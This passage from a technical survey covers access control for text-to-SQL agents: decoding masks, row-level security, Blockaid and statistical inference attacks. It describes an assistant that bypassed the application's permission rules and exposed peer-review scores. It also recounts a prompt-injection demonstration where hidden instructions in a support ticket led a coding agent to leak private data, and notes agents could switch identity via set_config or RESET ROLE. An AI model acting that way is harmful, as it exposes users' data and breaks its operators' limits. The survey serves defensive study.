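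Grammar constraints still help some models write SQL. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), every model tested did better on Spider's 1,034 development questions with a grammar than without one. But PICARD only checks whether a query is valid, so it would accept `SELECT name, salary FROM staff` even from a user who may not see salaries. Using the same method for access control requires a mask that also accounts for which data the user may see.

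### A salary column allowed only inside an average

In *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026) built such a mask, called PCC-SQL. They argue that a rule which only permits or forbids a column is too crude, because the same column can be harmless in one part of a query and revealing in another. PCC-SQL gives each column one of four policies and distinguishes four ways a query can use it, which they call usage roles. These are unrelated to database roles.

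| Column policy | Output, grouping or sorting | Join condition | Filter | Inside COUNT, SUM or AVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ConditionOnly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AggregateOnly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden | No | No | No | No |

MIN and MAX are not on the list of aggregate functions, which makes sense because the highest salary is one person's salary.

A query q is safe under a policy assignment P if every column c in it appears only in a permitted usage role ρ:

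$$\text{safe}(q, P) \iff \forall (c, \rho) \in \text{cols}(q): \ \text{perm}(P(c), \rho)$$

In the part of SQL that PCC-SQL supports, the text written so far is enough to determine how the query will use the next column. A component called the state tracker rereads this text before each token and notes the current clause and any open aggregate function. When a column name is due, the mask permits only the columns in this set:

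$$\text{Allowed} = \{\, c \in \text{Scope} \mid \text{perm}(P(c), \rho) \,\}$$

The scope contains the columns of the tables in the current part of the query. A column name may span several tokens, so the mask permits a token only if it can still lead to an allowed name.

Suppose the shop makes `name` and `job` public, `id` ConditionOnly and `salary` AggregateOnly, and a team leader asks what each driver earns. The model starts with `SELECT`. The next column would be output, so the mask permits `name` and `job` but not `salary`. The model may write `AVG(` instead, because that is a function and not a column. Inside the brackets, `salary` is allowed. After `FROM staff WHERE`, the next column would be a filter, so the mask blocks `salary` again and permits `id`, `name` and `job`. The finished query could be:

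```
SELECT AVG(salary) FROM staff WHERE job = 'driver'
```

The team leader learns the drivers' average pay. The block on filters also prevents searches that narrow down a colleague's pay. But the mask doesn't ensure that the model queries the average. A weaker model might write `SELECT name, job FROM staff`, which also follows the rules but doesn't answer the question.

If no column is allowed at the current position, PCC-SQL forces the model to stop, discards the partial query, and returns REFUSE. It does the same if the query uses unsupported SQL, refers to a column outside its scope, or fails a final check.

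The policy has a gap that even a perfect mask would leave open:

```
SELECT AVG(salary) FROM staff WHERE name = 'Ruth Klein'
```

This query uses `salary` only inside an average and `name` only as a filter, so it meets the definition of safe. But if only one employee has that name, the average is her salary. Preventing this requires a rule about how many people must contribute to a result, like the ten-patient minimum that DataLawyer could check. Miyamoto and colleagues explicitly leave such guarantees out of scope.

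### PCC-SQL against prompting, retries and a second model

Miyamoto and colleagues assigned the four policies to the columns of Spider and BIRD by a set of rules. Columns with names such as `email` or `ssn` became Hidden, for example, and most columns that the reference queries used in joins became ConditionOnly. All methods used the same prompt, which stated the policies and told the model to refuse if it couldn't comply. The results below are percentages for Spider's 1,034 questions, apart from tokens, which are averages per question:

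| Method | Model | Leakage | Coverage | Recovery | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 30.7 | 50.1 | 2.9 | 525 |
| Up to three retries | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 0.4 | 50.2 | 3.1 | 740 |
| Same model checks the query | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 13.0 | 28.1 | 0.9 | 990 |
| PCC-SQL | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 0.0 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 521 |
| Prompt only | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 4.8 | 25.8 | 1.4 | 499 |
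| Up to three retries | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 0.0 | 25.0 | 1.1 | 533 |
| Same model checks the query | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 1.4 | 18.3 | 0.3 | 654 |
| PCC-SQL | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 0.0 | 80.6 | 75.1 | 532 |

Leakage is the share of all questions for which the system returned a query that broke the policy. Coverage is the share for which it returned a compliant query that ran without an error. Recovery is coverage measured only on the questions whose reference query broke the policy, where the system had to find a permitted alternative.

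PCC-SQL had no leakage with any of the three open models on any of the three benchmarks, one of which was the version of Spider that Klisura and colleagues built. This follows from the design, so the result mainly confirms that the code works. The comparison with retries makes the advantage look larger than it is. The retry method already uses a program that detects violations, and a developer could discard any query that still fails after the last attempt. Leakage would then come only from violations that the program missed.

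PCC-SQL needs only one attempt, so it used at most about 10 percent more tokens than prompting alone. Token counts don't include the time its state tracker takes to reread the query.

Recovery is harder to interpret. A query counts as recovered if it is compliant and runs, whether or not it helps the user. Under Fei and colleagues' definitions, the same query would be a violation, because the model answered a question it should have refused. In the shop, an average salary and a list of names and jobs would both count as recoveries, though only the average might satisfy the team leader.

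The tests also contain few cases like the salary example. In the Spider reference queries, only 23 uses of a column broke an AggregateOnly policy, compared with 274 for ConditionOnly and 154 for Hidden. The BIRD queries had no AggregateOnly violations. The high recovery figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a model replaces a list of salaries with an average.

### Compliant but wrong

Miyamoto and colleagues also checked the results for questions whose reference query was permitted. With PCC-SQL, the 32B model got 48.2 percent right on Spider and 18.2 percent on BIRD. It returned a compliant, working query for 661 of the 823 permitted BIRD questions, but only 150 of these queries gave the right result. On databases as difficult as BIRD's, an application that shows such results to users without further checks would usually give them wrong results.

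Much of this is due to the weakness of the model rather than to the mask. With the prompt alone, the 32B model refused so many questions that it got only 33.8 percent right on Spider and 4.9 percent on BIRD, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 69.4 and 45.2 percent. The smaller models, however, were less accurate with PCC-SQL than without it. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 58.8 to 47.2 percent on Spider and from 17.7 to 11.4 percent on BIRD.

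In theory, a mask shouldn't reduce accuracy on permitted questions. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with the same prompt and reasoning, masking can't lower the probability of a right answer that satisfies the constraint. If Y* is that answer and Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t on the way to it, then:

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq P(Y^*)$$

Each Z_t is at most 1, so dividing by their product never lowers the probability. In tests on maths and word puzzles with open models of up to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and output format were the same.

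PCC-SQL always picks the highest-scoring permitted token. If a model would have written a correct and compliant query without the mask, an accurate mask would permit every token of it, so the smaller models' losses must have another cause. The accuracy figures count any query with the right result, so some of the prompted models' correct queries may have broken the policy. Miyamoto and colleagues acknowledge that PCC-SQL also refuses some questions it could have answered safely.

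When the mask blocks what the model would have written, it can distort the choice among the remaining options. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits, where a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros. The 17 valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If a model gives all strings equal probability, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. But the mask permits both digits at the first position, so the model starts with 0 half the time. The mask then forces four more zeros, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

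The mask checks whether a valid ending exists but, as *GrammarRL* (2026) points out, ignores how much probability the model gives that ending. Accounting for this exactly would require summing the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is generally impractical. According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the distortion is greatest when the model gives permitted tokens little probability. Permitted tokens are likely to have low probability when someone asks for forbidden data. A model that writes `SELECT name,` because it is about to add `salary` can't go back when the mask blocks `salary`, and must finish a query that it might not have started without that column.

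### Limits of a mask

PCC-SQL doesn't support UNION and similar operations, named subqueries, window functions or CASE expressions. About 92 percent of the reference queries in Spider and BIRD stay within these limits, but the queries behind a company's own reports may not.

The mask also needs access to the model's token scores. Miyamoto and colleagues used Claude through a commercial service that didn't let them change the scores, so they could test it only with prompts, retries and feedback. An organization in the same position would have to switch to a model it can run itself to use the mask, and might lose more correct answers from the switch than it gains from the mask.

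PCC-SQL's policies cover columns but not rows. If `amount` is public, a customer's agent can read the amount of every order. PCC-SQL also checks each query separately, so the mask can't prevent disclosure through a combination of permitted queries.

Like a validator's parser, the state tracker may parse a query differently from the database. If it misidentifies where a clause ends, it may apply the wrong column policy. The mask applies only to text that passes through the decoder. If the agent can run a script that connects to the database, that script could assemble the word `salary` from pieces that a mask on SQL output would not detect.

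### What a mask adds when the database would refuse anyway

If the database permissions are right, a mask adds no security for columns that a user may never read, because the database would reject the query anyway. Fei and colleagues also want the database to keep making the final decision.

A policy such as AggregateOnly restricts how a query may use a column, which ordinary column permissions don't do. In PostgreSQL, a role that may read a column can display it, filter by it or average it. In Miyamoto and colleagues' tests, 66.2 percent of the Spider questions and 53.7 percent of the BIRD questions had a permitted reference query when all four policies were available. When a column could only be Public or Hidden, this fell to 36.8 and 11.9 percent, partly because hiding a column such as a customer number also blocks every join that uses it. The finer policies account for this difference,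 and a validator could also apply them to a finished query.

The benefit of the mask itself is a usable query on the first attempt. When a database rejects a forbidden query with an error, the user gets no answer and doesn't learn whether a permitted alternative exists. A mask can push a weak model towards a permitted query. For the 32B model, retries turned most violations into refusals, while the mask often produced a compliant query.

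A stronger model may do better with an error message. When Claude Opus 4.5 broke the policy, the retry method showed it which column it had misused and how. Its leakage on Spider fell from 20.4 to 0.5 percent, and its accuracy on permitted questions rose from 69.4 to 76.9 percent, compared with PCC-SQL's best result of 48.2 percent. On BIRD, accuracy barely changed and leakage fell from 17.8 to 5.0 percent, so a validator or the database would still have to stop the remaining violations. An error message also lets the agent explain to the team leader that it has given an average because individual salaries are confidential. A mask gives the model no message, so the application has to tell users that the answer may be for a different question from the one they asked.

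## Views and row-level security

Templates, validators and masks restrict the text of a query. An administrator can instead let the agent use all of SQL and restrict the data its queries can reach. The database enforces this restriction on every statement it receives, regardless of who or what wrote it, but the protection depends on the identity under which the statement runs.

### Grants and minimal roles

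The basic tool is SQL's GRANT statement, which lets a role perform a given operation on a given table. Suppose the shop now sells in two regions, north and south, and has added a `region` column to `orders`. The sales staff want an agent that answers questions about orders, and the administrator creates a role for it:

```
CREATE ROLE sales_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO sales_agent;
GRANT SELECT (id, name) ON customers TO sales_agent;
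```

This role can read every order and every customer's name. Any other request returns an error, even `SELECT * FROM customers`, because the star stands for all columns, including email and postal addresses.

Under the principle of least privilege, an application should have access only to what the user it is serving may see, as Zhang, Panda and Shenker (2023) explain in *Access Control for Database Applications*. Ordinary SQL grants can't always enforce this, because they apply to whole tables or columns. For example, a grant on the shop's `orders` table can't limit northern sales staff to northern orders. *Fine Grained Authorization Through Predicated Grants*, by Chaudhuri, Dutta and Sudarshan, describes this limitation and proposes adding conditions to grants.

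A view can:

```
CREATE VIEW north_orders AS
  SELECT id, customer_id, order_date, status, amount
  FROM orders WHERE region = 'north';
GRANT SELECT ON north_orders TO north_agent;
```

The role `north_agent` has no rights on `orders`, but it can filter, join and average the rows of `north_orders` in any way that SQL allows. To use views in an existing web application, programmers have to work out which view each query should name, a drawback that Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Blockaid*. An agent has no old queries to rewrite, so the developer can describe `north_orders` to it in place of `orders`. But a separate view for each of a thousand customers would be impractical.

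### Query modification

Stonebraker and Wong found a way around this in 1974, while building INGRES, an early relational database at Berkeley. *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification* describes a system that lets users query the ordinary tables and adds the restrictions to each query before running it.

Each rule for a user consists of a list of columns and a condition. For every table that a query mentions, the system notes which columns the query uses and finds the user's rules that cover all of them. If the query's own condition is Q and the conditions of those rules are Q₁ to Qₖ, the system replaces Q with:

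$$Q \wedge (Q_1 \vee Q_2 \vee \dots \vee Q_k)$$

Suppose an employee in the north asks for large or refunded orders, and the agent writes:

```
SELECT id, amount FROM orders
WHERE amount > 500 OR status = 'refunded'
```

The system runs this instead:

```
SELECT id, amount FROM orders
WHERE (amount > 500 OR status = 'refunded') AND region = 'north'
```

A validator has to check that an OR doesn't bypass a required filter, but here the system puts the agent's whole condition in brackets and adds the filter outside them, so the agent can't omit or bypass it. Stonebraker and Wong expected the overhead to be negligible in most cases, because the added condition may let the database use an index that speeds up the search.

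Their method sometimes withheld data the user was entitled to see. In one example, Jones may see names, salaries and managers only for employees who earn more than their managers. If Jones asks who earns more than their manager, the query uses the table twice, once for employees and once for managers, and the system applies the rule both times. Jones gets only employees whose managers also earn more than their own managers. A plain request for names and salaries would have returned everyone Jones was looking for.

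Commercial databases later adopted the idea. *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004) describes Oracle's version, in which the administrator writes a function that returns a condition. Whenever a query uses the protected table, Oracle calls the function, adds the condition to the query and runs it. The function can return no condition for an administrator and `owner = USER` for everyone else. Oracle can also check changes, so a user who tries to insert a row owned by someone else gets an error.

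In PostgreSQL, where the feature is called row-level security, the shop's rule could look like this:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_region ON orders FOR SELECT
  USING (region = (SELECT region FROM assignments
                   WHERE login = current_user));
```

The table `assignments` lists each employee's login and region, and employees can read but not change it. One policy now covers the whole sales staff. If no policy applies to a role, that role sees no rows, so forgetting a policy hides data instead of exposing it.

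The exemptions are easier to overlook. Superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS permission see every row, as does the table's owner by default. A view can also bypass the restriction. By default, PostgreSQL applies the policies that hold for the view's owner, so a view that a superuser creates over `orders` returns rows from both regions to anyone allowed to read it.

### A regional average reported as the company's

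Suppose the north had 400 orders in November, worth €62 on average, and the south had 600, worth €87 on average. An employee in the north asks, "What was our average order in November?" The agent writes a correct query for the average of all November orders, PostgreSQL adds the filter for the north, and the result is 62. The agent reports that the company's average order was €62, when it was €77.

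The same filter distorts other answers:

| Question | Correct answer | Answer for the northern employee |
|---|---|---|
| How many orders did we get in November? | 1,000 | 400 |
| How much were they worth? | €77,000 | €24,800 |
| What was the average order? | €77 | €62 |
| Which customers have never ordered? | The customers with no orders | The same customers, plus all those who have ordered only in the south |

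The last answer assumes that the employee can see all customers. If the agent then offers everyone on the list a discount on their first order, some of the shop's regular customers will get the offer.

Stonebraker and Wong noticed that filtering rows can make averages misleading. In their example, a user who may see only the toy department asks for the average salary in the company and gets the toy department's average, which "is probably not what he wants". In their sample table of six employees, that is 12,500 instead of 18,500. They also let administrators exempt averages over a whole table from the filter. The user would then get 18,500, but adding a condition that every employee meets would change the result back to 12,500. Stonebraker and Wong accepted that logically identical queries could give different answers in exchange for flexibility.

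Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004), in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, wanted queries to be valid only if the permitted data could answer them. They named the older approach the Truman model, after the film whose hero doesn't know that his world is a television set. Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues, in *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, define it by an equation. If D is the database and D_u is the part that user u may see, the system replaces the query Q with a safe query Q_s such that:

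$$Q_s(D) = Q(D_u)$$

The database answers a query as if the data the user is allowed to see were the whole database. If a student who can see only her own grades asks for the highest grade in a course, she gets her own highest grade in that course and may conclude that she is the best in the class.

Nothing secret leaks in any of these cases. Wang, Yu and colleagues, in *On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases*, therefore separate security from soundness. An answer is sound if everything in it also appears in the unrestricted answer, even if some things are left out. In their example of an unsound answer, a system replaces forbidden values with blanks, and a user asks for all customers except those aged 25 or over. Nick is 34, but the user may not see his age, so the system fails to exclude him. The €62 average and the extra customers in the table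 are unsound in the same way.

An employee using a sales screen may know that it covers only the north. The agent gets a table description and a number, with no region given in either. The developer can have the tool attach a note such as "only northern orders included" to each result. Since the model may leave the note out of its reply, the application could also display it beside the answer.

### Refusing a query instead of narrowing it

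In a non-Truman system, the database either runs a query unchanged or refuses it. The administrator defines the permitted data as a set of views, and users still write queries against the ordinary tables. A query may run if the views determine its answer, which means that two databases with identical views must always give the same result:

$$\big[\,V(D_1) = V(D_2) \text{ for every permitted view } V\,\big] \;\Rightarrow\; Q(D_1) = Q(D_2)$$

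This must hold for every pair of possible databases D₁ and D₂.

Suppose views let the northern employee see all northern orders and the whole company's number of orders and total revenue for each month. The employee can then work out the company's average order for November by dividing €77,000 by 1,000 to get €77, but can't work out its largest order. If the largest northern order was €300, the south might have had an order of €900 or none above €300, with the same total either way. The database would therefore run the query for the average and refuse the one for the largest order. Row-level security can't make this distinction, because it only decides which rows of `orders` a query can use.

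A refusal also helps the agent describe its answer correctly. If the agent responds by adding `region = 'north'` to its query, the condition is in its context when it writes the reply, so it has a reason to say "the largest order in the north". It has no such reason when the database adds the filter silently.

A query can be harmless from one user but not from another. Zhang and Mendelzon's *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment* gives the example of a company where employees may see progress reports on projects they work on. An employee asks who has submitted reports on both of two projects. The employee's views can answer this only if the employee works on both. A test that considers every possible database must reject the query even then. Conditional validity, which Rizvi and colleagues introduced, considers only databases that match what the employee's views currently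 show, so it allows the query for someone who works on both.

Zhang and Mendelzon's method tries to rewrite the query in terms of the views. It relies on a comparison that computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete problems, even for simple queries made only of joins and equality conditions. The broader question of whether the views determine the answer, by any method of computing it, is undecidable even for these simple queries, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case. A program can still settle many of the cases that arise in practice.

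### Blockaid

Blockaid, built by Zhang and colleagues, does this for web applications. It sits between the application and the database and checks each query against a policy made of views, taking into account who is logged in and the earlier queries and results from the same page request. For example, a calendar application's policy may let users see only the events they attend. Blockaid then blocks a query for the title of event 5 unless an earlier query in the same request returned a row showing that the user attends that event.

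Blockaid treats a query as a violation if two databases could agree on the views and match the earlier results but give different answers to the new query. It writes this condition as a logical formula and passes it to several solvers, programs that search for a way to make a formula true. If a solver proves that no such pair of databases exists, Blockaid sends the query on unchanged. If a solver finds a pair, or if no solver finishes within five seconds, Blockaid blocks the query. Undecidability can therefore lead Blockaid to block a legitimate query, but not to expose data.

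Solvers often take hundreds of milliseconds per query, and a page may need dozens of queries, so Blockaid saves its decisions in a general form. After approving the query about event 5, it removes earlier queries that didn't matter to the decision and replaces the specific user and event with variables. The resulting template allows user x to see the details of event y if x attends y. Blockaid verifies the template with a solver and then applies it to other users and events without running the solver again.

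Zhang and colleagues tested Blockaid on three existing applications: diaspora*, a social network; Spree, a program for online shops; and Autolab, which manages university courses. The table gives median loading times for the page in each application that took longest without saved decisions:

| Application | Views in the policy | Lines of code changed | Without Blockaid | Decisions saved | No saved decisions |
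|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diaspora* | 108 | 19 | 171 ms | 176 ms | 2.6 s |
| Spree | 84 | 64 | 164 ms | 173 ms | 39 s |
| Autolab | 57 | 96 | 474 ms | 504 ms | 72 s |

Blockaid added 2 to 12 percent to the median loading time of the pages tested when it had saved decisions for every query. It didn't block any legitimate query in these tests.

An agent that writes free-form SQL would benefit less from saved decisions. A web application sends the same few kinds of query with different values, while an agent's queries also vary in structure, so more of them would need a solver. Blockaid also doesn't save refusals, because Zhang and colleagues expected forbidden queries to be rare once an application had been tested. The solver's delays may be acceptable in a chat, where the user already waits for the model.

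A bigger obstacle is that Blockaid treats a request for a sum as a request for every amount in it. It would refuse to give the company's total revenue to anyone who can't see every order. It also doesn't support GROUP BY, and analysts often need totals and groups. Blockaid assumes that users will see whatever data the application fetches. The researchers had to change Spree because it fetched an order before checking whether the user was allowed to view it. For an agent, though, the assumption is already reasonable, since every row that a query returns enters the model's context.

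Blockaid controls only reading. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* makes the broader criticism that the definitions of security in work on both models assume an attacker who can only run SELECT statements. Those definitions guarantee nothing against an attacker who can also change the data or the policy, as an agent with write permission might.

### Whose permissions apply

Row-level security can hide the south's orders from a user in the north only if PostgreSQL can identify the user behind each query. Many web applications use one shared login for everyone and store the current user's ID in a session setting, which the security policies read. This works when programmers write all the queries, but an agent that can write its own SQL can change the setting by calling `set_config`, even within a SELECT statement. If the connection stays open, the agent's next query runs as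 another user. Switching the shared login to a less powerful role has the same weakness, because the agent can switch back with `RESET ROLE`.

The policy on `orders` avoids this by using `current_user`, provided each employee has a separate login that can't switch to other roles. Like a customer number that the application binds to a template, the identity must come from a source the model can't change. If separate logins aren't practical, a validator has to block every statement and function that could change the identity.

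### An assistant that bypassed the application's rules

*Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Platonov and Turner, 2026) describes an assistant that didn't use the permissions of the employee using it. The software consultancy Evil Martians gave Ocean, the assistant in its internal staffing application, a tool that accepted any single SELECT statement. The developers blocked changes to the data but didn't restrict what Ocean could read, because much of the data was open to all staff. The company then moved its peer reviews into the same application.

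To test whether these were exposed, the developers asked Ocean for all active review assignments in demonstration data, with the feedback and scores. Ocean returned everything and added the reviewers' names, which nobody had requested. The question contained no injection or trick. The application's rules about who could see reviews were in its Ruby code, which Ocean bypassed by sending SQL directly to the database.

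The application ran on SQLite, a small database system that has neither roles for individual users nor row-level security. The developers also didn't want to repeat their rules in database views or trust a query rewriter of their own, so they declared in the Ruby code which rows and columns of each table Ocean could show the current user. Ocean can't use a table that has no declaration. It can write SQL for tables that are open to everyone. For the other declared tables, it has a second tool, which applies the declared limits and supports only exact filters, a choice of columns, simple sorting and a row limit.

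This is somewhat less convenient. In one successful run, the user asked which projects they had shared with the people they were due to review. Ocean made six tool calls because it had to fetch the review assignments through the restricted tool, then use the resulting ID in separate SQL queries. The model never received the feedback or scores.

After the change, Ocean refused too many requests. When an employee asked for all reviews in the company, it replied that it had no tool for that, although the employee was entitled to see some of them. The developers added to the prompt that "all" means all the rows the user may see, and Ocean then returned those rows. This fixed the over-refusal by moving from the non-Truman model towards the Truman model. If Ocean doesn't mention the limit, an employee who can see two reviews may think the company has only two.

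### An agent above row-level security

Many developers who host PostgreSQL databases on Supabase rely on row-level security to keep their users' data separate. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) discusses a July 2025 demonstration by the security group General Analysis. In it, a developer asked a coding assistant to list recent support tickets. The assistant used Supabase's MCP server, which connected under an administrative role that bypasses row-level security. One ticket contained an attacker's hidden instructions. The assistant followed them, reading private data from another table and writing it into the ticket's conversation, where the attacker could see it.

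Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) maintains that row-level security remains fully enforced under MCP, and acknowledges that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. The policies, however, did not restrict the assistant's role. Supabase also reports that no customer is known to have had data leaked this way.

Supabase had tried to make the model resist hidden instructions by wrapping query results in warnings and experimenting with models that detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped the assistant from writing the data into the ticket, but not from reading the data or sending it out through another tool.

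Supabase mainly advises against ever connecting agents to production data, and recommends test databases or anonymised copies instead. That suits a developer building an application, but not the shop's support agent, which has to look up real orders. The company also recommends that users approve each tool call by hand, but warns that they get tired of doing so.

Running each query under the end user's identity would have prevented the disclosure at Evil Martians, because the employee had no right to the scores. It might not have helped in the Supabase demonstration, because the developer, like the shop's manager with the hostile ticket, could presumably read the private data too. A role that could read only the tickets would have been enough for the task and left the attacker little to steal. The safest role is limited to what both the user and the task require.

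### Writing and checking the policy

All of this assumes that someone has written down who may see what. Existing applications typically have no separate access policy, and Zhang and colleagues call writing one by hand tedious and prone to errors. The rules are checks and filters scattered through the code, and whoever has to write the policy may not have written the code. Someone also needs to check whether users could infer sensitive facts from the answers the policy permits.

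The Blockaid experiments support this. One researcher needed about a month to write the policy for Spree, partly because of special cases such as normally hidden products that become visible when someone filters for items on back order. The work also uncovered two faulty access checks in Autolab, including one that let students download a handout before its release. Writing the policy alongside the code for a new application should be easier.

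*Extracting Database Access-Control Policies From Web Applications* (Zhang, Bali and colleagues, 2024) presents Ote, a tool that tries to extract the policy from the code automatically. Ote runs a Ruby on Rails application many times, choosing inputs that lead it down different paths. It records each query and the conditions that led to it, then condenses the records into a set of views. If the code shows a course's grades only after confirming that the user is an instructor, the policy includes a view that lets instructors see the grades for their own courses. A language model identifies branches of the code unrelated to data access, which cuts the running time from potentially days to hours.

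Ote found errors in two policies that members of the team had written by hand, including views that revealed sensitive data to the wrong users. Reviewing its output also exposed a mistake they had made in an application's code, which had silently disabled an access check. Ote can miss queries and conditions, so a person still has to review the result, but judging whether a view makes sense is easier than coming up with it. An agent could also use the reviewed views to combine the data in new ways without reaching anything that the application's pages don't already show.

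An organisation may instead have a policy in ordinary language that nobody has translated into permissions. Subramaniam and Krishnan (2024), in *Intent-Based Access Control*, present a system called LLM4AC, and a more general version called DePLOI, for this task. A person fills in a table with roles as rows, database tables or views as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells. A language model turns the entries into GRANT statements. In a separate audit, a model compares the database's actual permissions with the written policy. If P is what the database allows and P* is what the policy allows, the database complies when, for every user u and statement t:

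$$P(u, t) \Rightarrow P^*(u, t)$$

This definition catches excess permissions but not missing ones, so a database that lets nobody do anything would comply.

In an early test on synthetic policy documents, asking ChatGPT for the GRANT statements almost always failed. An existing text-to-SQL method built on the same model scored 1.0 on simple policies and 0.69 on the hardest type, which combined views with the right to pass permissions on. Auditing worked better, with F1 scores of up to 0.99. Today's models would probably do better at both, but a single wrong GRANT can still expose a whole table. Subramaniam and Krishnan intend the user to check the output and correct it with the help of the audit report before applying it.

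Developers can also test a policy by trying to break it. Platonov and Turner put a fake secret into a settings table and ask Ocean to print the table's contents. The test fails if the secret appears in the answer, or if Ocean even tries to read the table with SQL. Ordinary code makes both checks, so no model decides whether a leak has occurred. The 14 tests of this kind cover only failures the developers have already thought of, and they use a separate set of 50 test conversations to look for problems across a wider range of users and questions.

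## What permitted queries reveal in combination

Grants, views and row-level security determine which data a query may use, but not what a user can work out from several answers. Suppose the shop has eleven employees and lets a team leader see average salaries but no individual ones. Two questions are enough to get around this:

| Question | Average | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| What do all eleven employees earn on average? | €50,000 | €550,000 |
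| What do the ten employees other than the manager earn on average? | €48,000 | €480,000 |

The manager earns the difference, €70,000. Inference means learning a protected value from answers that the policy allows. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that even innocuous statistics contain "small vestiges" of the data behind them. A mask or validator that permits `salary` only inside an average would accept both queries.

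### Trackers

A minimum group size of ten still allows both questions, so the database also has to refuse groups that leave out only a few people. If every answer must cover at least two employees and leave out at least two, the database refuses both questions. The team leader can instead ask about the five drivers, who earn €46,000 on average, or €230,000 in total, and then about the drivers and the manager together, who earn €50,000 on average, or €300,000 in total. The difference is again €70,000, the manager's salary.

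Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), proved that this works in general. Let n be the number of people in the database, and suppose that each answer must cover at least k of them and leave out at least k. A general tracker is a group T that contains at least 2k people and leaves out at least 2k. If C is a group too small to query, q(X) is the total for group X, and T̄ is everyone outside T, then:

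$$q(C) = q(C \cup T) + q(C \cup \bar{T}) - q(T) - q(\bar{T})$$

Together, the first two totals count the members of C twice and everyone else once. The other two add up to the total for everyone, so subtracting them leaves the total for C. All four queries meet the size rule. The same tracker works for any group that is too small to query directly, and any group of four to seven of the eleven employees can serve as a tracker.

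Raising the minimum group size, k, doesn't help much. General trackers, which are groups whose permitted statistics can be combined to work out forbidden ones, can exist until k exceeds a quarter of the database's n records. A similar method with two overlapping groups works until k reaches a third of n. At that limit, every answer must cover between one and two thirds of the database, so nobody can ask about a small department. Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite a result that, if all values in each category are equally likely, often more than 99 percent of possible groups are trackers. They conclude that a database can't provide exact statistics for arbitrary groups and also keep every individual's data secret.

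### Checking past queries

The database could instead take earlier answers into account. *Secure Databases* (1979) points out that access control keeps no record of the information already given out, and query auditing adds one. For totals and averages, the auditor treats each answer as an equation with the salaries as unknowns. Before answering a new query, it checks whether the new answer, combined with the earlier ones, would determine anyone's salary. After giving the average for all eleven employees, it would refuse to give the average for everyone except the manager.

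Auditing makes answers depend on the order of the questions. If someone first asks for the average without the manager, the auditor must refuse the average for the whole staff from then on. Two users can also get around the auditor by asking one question each and comparing answers. To prevent this, the auditor has to combine their histories, and then one user's harmless question can block another's. Changes to the data can also reveal a salary. Suppose the team leader asks for the average pay before and after a twelfth employee joins, and it falls from €50,000 to €49,500. Total pay has risen from €550,000 to €594,000, so the newcomer earns €44,000.

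A refusal can itself reveal a secret. Suppose a user knows that the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Carla is €60,000, and asks for the highest among Ana and Ben. If the answer is also €60,000, it doesn't reveal anyone's exact salary, so the auditor gives it. A lower answer would show that Carla earns €60,000, so the auditor refuses, but the user can infer this from the refusal. The auditor can avoid this by deciding whether to answer without looking at the salaries, which means refusing in both cases.

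Controlled query evaluation also accounts for what users know from elsewhere. The system starts with a list of facts the user is assumed to know and adds each answer to it. Before replying, it checks whether the answer, combined with the list, would let the user deduce a secret. If so, it refuses or, in some designs, gives a false answer. Someone has to write the initial list, and if it omits a fact the user knows, the system may give an answer that reveals a secret.

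Agents make that list harder to write because a language model has broad general knowledge and may be able to search the web. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that agents could identify people by combining outside information with clues that identified nobody on their own. Safeguards reduced the risk but could also make the agents worse at legitimate tasks.

### Noise and the privacy budget

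Differential privacy adds random noise to answers so that they depend very little on any one person. In the standard definition, which *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) uses, D and D′ are databases that differ in one individual. A mechanism M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible answers:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

With ε = 0.1, including someone's data can make an answer at most about 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which offers little protection.

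One person can change a count of people by at most 1, so the mechanism adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the average error is 10, and the error stays below 30 about 95 percent of the time. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of around 1,000 customers who ordered in November, but it makes a count of eleven staff useless. The noise distorts total pay even more. If the shop caps salaries at €100,000 for the calculation, one person can change the total by up to that amount, so the average error is €1,000,000 on a true total of €550,000.

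Noise alone doesn't stop a persistent user. If the database draws new noise each time, a user can repeat the question and average the answers. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, as Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*. The database therefore needs a privacy budget, the largest total ε it will spend on answers. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of successive queries add up. A budget of 1 could pay for any of these:

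| Number of counts | ε for each | Average error in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
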